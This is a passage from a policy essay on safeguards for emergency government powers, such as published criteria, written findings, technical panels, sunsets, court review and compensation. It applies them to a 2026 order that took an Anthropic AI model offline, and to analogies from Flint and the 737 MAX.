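Failing to use an emergency power can also cost lives. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from a river without treating it properly, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. Federal law lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue an emergency order when contaminated water threatens health and the state hasn't dealt with it. The agency's inspector general later found that its regional office had the authority and enough information to act by June 2015. The agency didn't issue its order until January 2016, and residents could have been drinking the water during those seven months.

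The regional office had the power to act, but its staff wrongly believed that the state's own efforts prevented them from using it. As described earlier, the FAA also let the 737 MAX fly after its own analysis had predicted more crashes. Officials have some reason to hesitate, because a mistaken shutdown brings complaints the same day, while the harm from waiting may never happen or may become a successor's problem.

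A law that restrains misuse can therefore make delay worse if it demands more proof or more signatures. Clear criteria can help with both misuse and delay, since an official who knows exactly when he may act has less excuse for waiting. A law could also require him to answer a serious technical warning in writing within a day or two, even if he decides to do nothing. Milder options would help as well. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for a middle course between inaction and a shutdown like the one in June.

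### Political use of ordinary powers

Abolishing exceptional powers wouldn't stop officials from punishing critics, because they can use ordinary ones. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop it, and had told one insurer that she would overlook some of its violations if it complied. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The same department will receive AI developers' incident reports under the RAISE Act.

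An agency can punish an organization just by demanding documents. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticized Elon Musk's social network X, to hand over a wide range of records. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliatory.

Ordinary procedure still protects a company better than an immediate stop order does, because the company can usually go to court before it loses anything except legal fees. Media Matters could keep publishing while it fought the demand, but a developer ordered to stop immediately loses its customers before it can argue its case.

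### Published criteria and equal treatment

The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that the wording of a legal test matters. A law about "any person" supported the designation, but a law about adversaries did not, even though the facts were nearly the same. A criterion as broad as "national security" would not have restrained anyone.

If Commerce had needed published criteria in June, Howard Lutnick would have had to identify a capability, such as finding unknown software flaws that no other public model could find. He might have struggled to show that Fable 5 met that test. Other developers would also know what to avoid. The agreement that ended the controls applied only to Anthropic's two models, and any developer still faces the threat of similar action, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

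Equal treatment of similar models is the best protection against favouring a rival. The FAA grounded every airline's 737 MAX, so no airline gained an advantage from flying the same aircraft. The June controls covered only Anthropic, although the reported technique also worked on an OpenAI model. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was meanwhile not enforcing the controls on AI models it had inherited from President Biden. OpenAI also came under pressure, but it received a request to limit GPT-5.6, while Anthropic received an order.

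A rule that officials must always treat similar models alike could do more harm than good if it made them shut down four models instead of one. A better rule would let them treat similar models differently only if they published a reason. In June, that rule would probably have led to a narrower measure, because officials would have hesitated to shut down every leading American model.

### Written findings and a technical panel

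Written findings restrain officials only if judges insist on actual reasons. One of the laws that Hegseth used requires a written determination that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He signed one, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it was boilerplate, with no sign that anyone had considered an alternative. The appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's showing under the other law.

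Written findings are still worth requiring because they preserve evidence. Michael's memo was dated after the two social media posts it was supposed to justify, which helped persuade Lin that the punishment came before the justification. In June, a requirement for written findings would have made officials explain why a three-day deadline for a repair wasn't enough and why the order also covered Mythos 5. An official can write two pages on those points in an afternoon, so the requirement would have caused little delay.

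Independent engineers could have corrected Michael's memo before Hegseth relied on it, since anyone familiar with the Pentagon's system would have known that Anthropic couldn't reach a deployed model. In June, a panel could have spent the weekend testing the Amazon researchers' technique on other public models. If it had found what Anthropic later reported, Lutnick would have had little reason to keep Fable 5 offline.

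Panel members should have no financial stake in any developer, which would rule out Amazon's staff as well as Anthropic's. They also shouldn't have a veto. If an official received a secret report that a Chinese group was using Mythos 5, the panel might not know about it, and the official would need to be able to act before the panel finished its tests. Requiring the panel's advice to be published afterwards, with secrets removed, would make it awkward for officials to ignore it without a good reason.

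### Court review, sunsets and notice to Congress

Prompt court review has the best record of these safeguards, but it usually depends on someone suing. Anthropic got its first injunction in the Pentagon case 17 days after filing. If it had sued on the evening of the June order and waited as long, an injunction would have come on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. A restraining order might have come sooner. But Anthropic didn't sue, perhaps because it needed the government's goodwill to get its models back.

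The seven-day rule for emergency wiretaps avoids this problem because it makes review automatic. Under a similar rule, the government would have had to defend its reading of export law by 19 June, and the ruling would have guided the next case.

An expiry date does little if the official who issued the order can renew it alone, as the Iran emergency shows. In May 2025 the Energy Department used a power limited to 90 days to keep open a Michigan coal plant that was about to close, then repeatedly renewed the order. *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to reconsider its decision against an order in that case. Time limits work better when renewal requires new evidence and someone else's consent.

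A 14-day limit would have ended the June order on 26 June, and Lutnick would have had to justify another four days without Fable 5. A seven-day limit would have mattered more, because it would have weakened his position while he was negotiating over Anthropic's future models.

Notice to the legislature has been the weakest safeguard. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for most of the Act's history it didn't. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters about Anthropic that left out the required discussion of milder measures.

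In June, four House members sent Lutnick detailed questions within six days despite receiving no formal notice, so a notice rule would have changed little by itself. A rule that orders expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress approves them would help more. That limit is far too long to have affected the June order, but it would prevent a temporary measure from becoming permanent.

### Compensation

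The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but a company that is ordered to stop operating usually gets nothing. During the Second World War, the government took over coal mines to keep them running, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it cover losses the takeover had caused one owner. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court refused the owners compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines.

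A stop order against an AI model is much more like the closure of the gold mines. Without a special statute, Anthropic would probably have received no compensation for its 18 days of lost sales, and customers such as Legion would have had an even weaker claim.

Compensation may not restrain officials much, because the money comes from taxpayers. The prospect of a large payout could also make a cautious official wait too long, as the Environmental Protection Agency did in Flint. A sensible statute would require compensation only for orders that a court found unjustified by the evidence available at the time, or for any period an order stayed in force after the danger had ended. In June, that would have left officials free to act on the first evening, but made the government pay for any days when Anthropic had a working repair and the talks were about something else.
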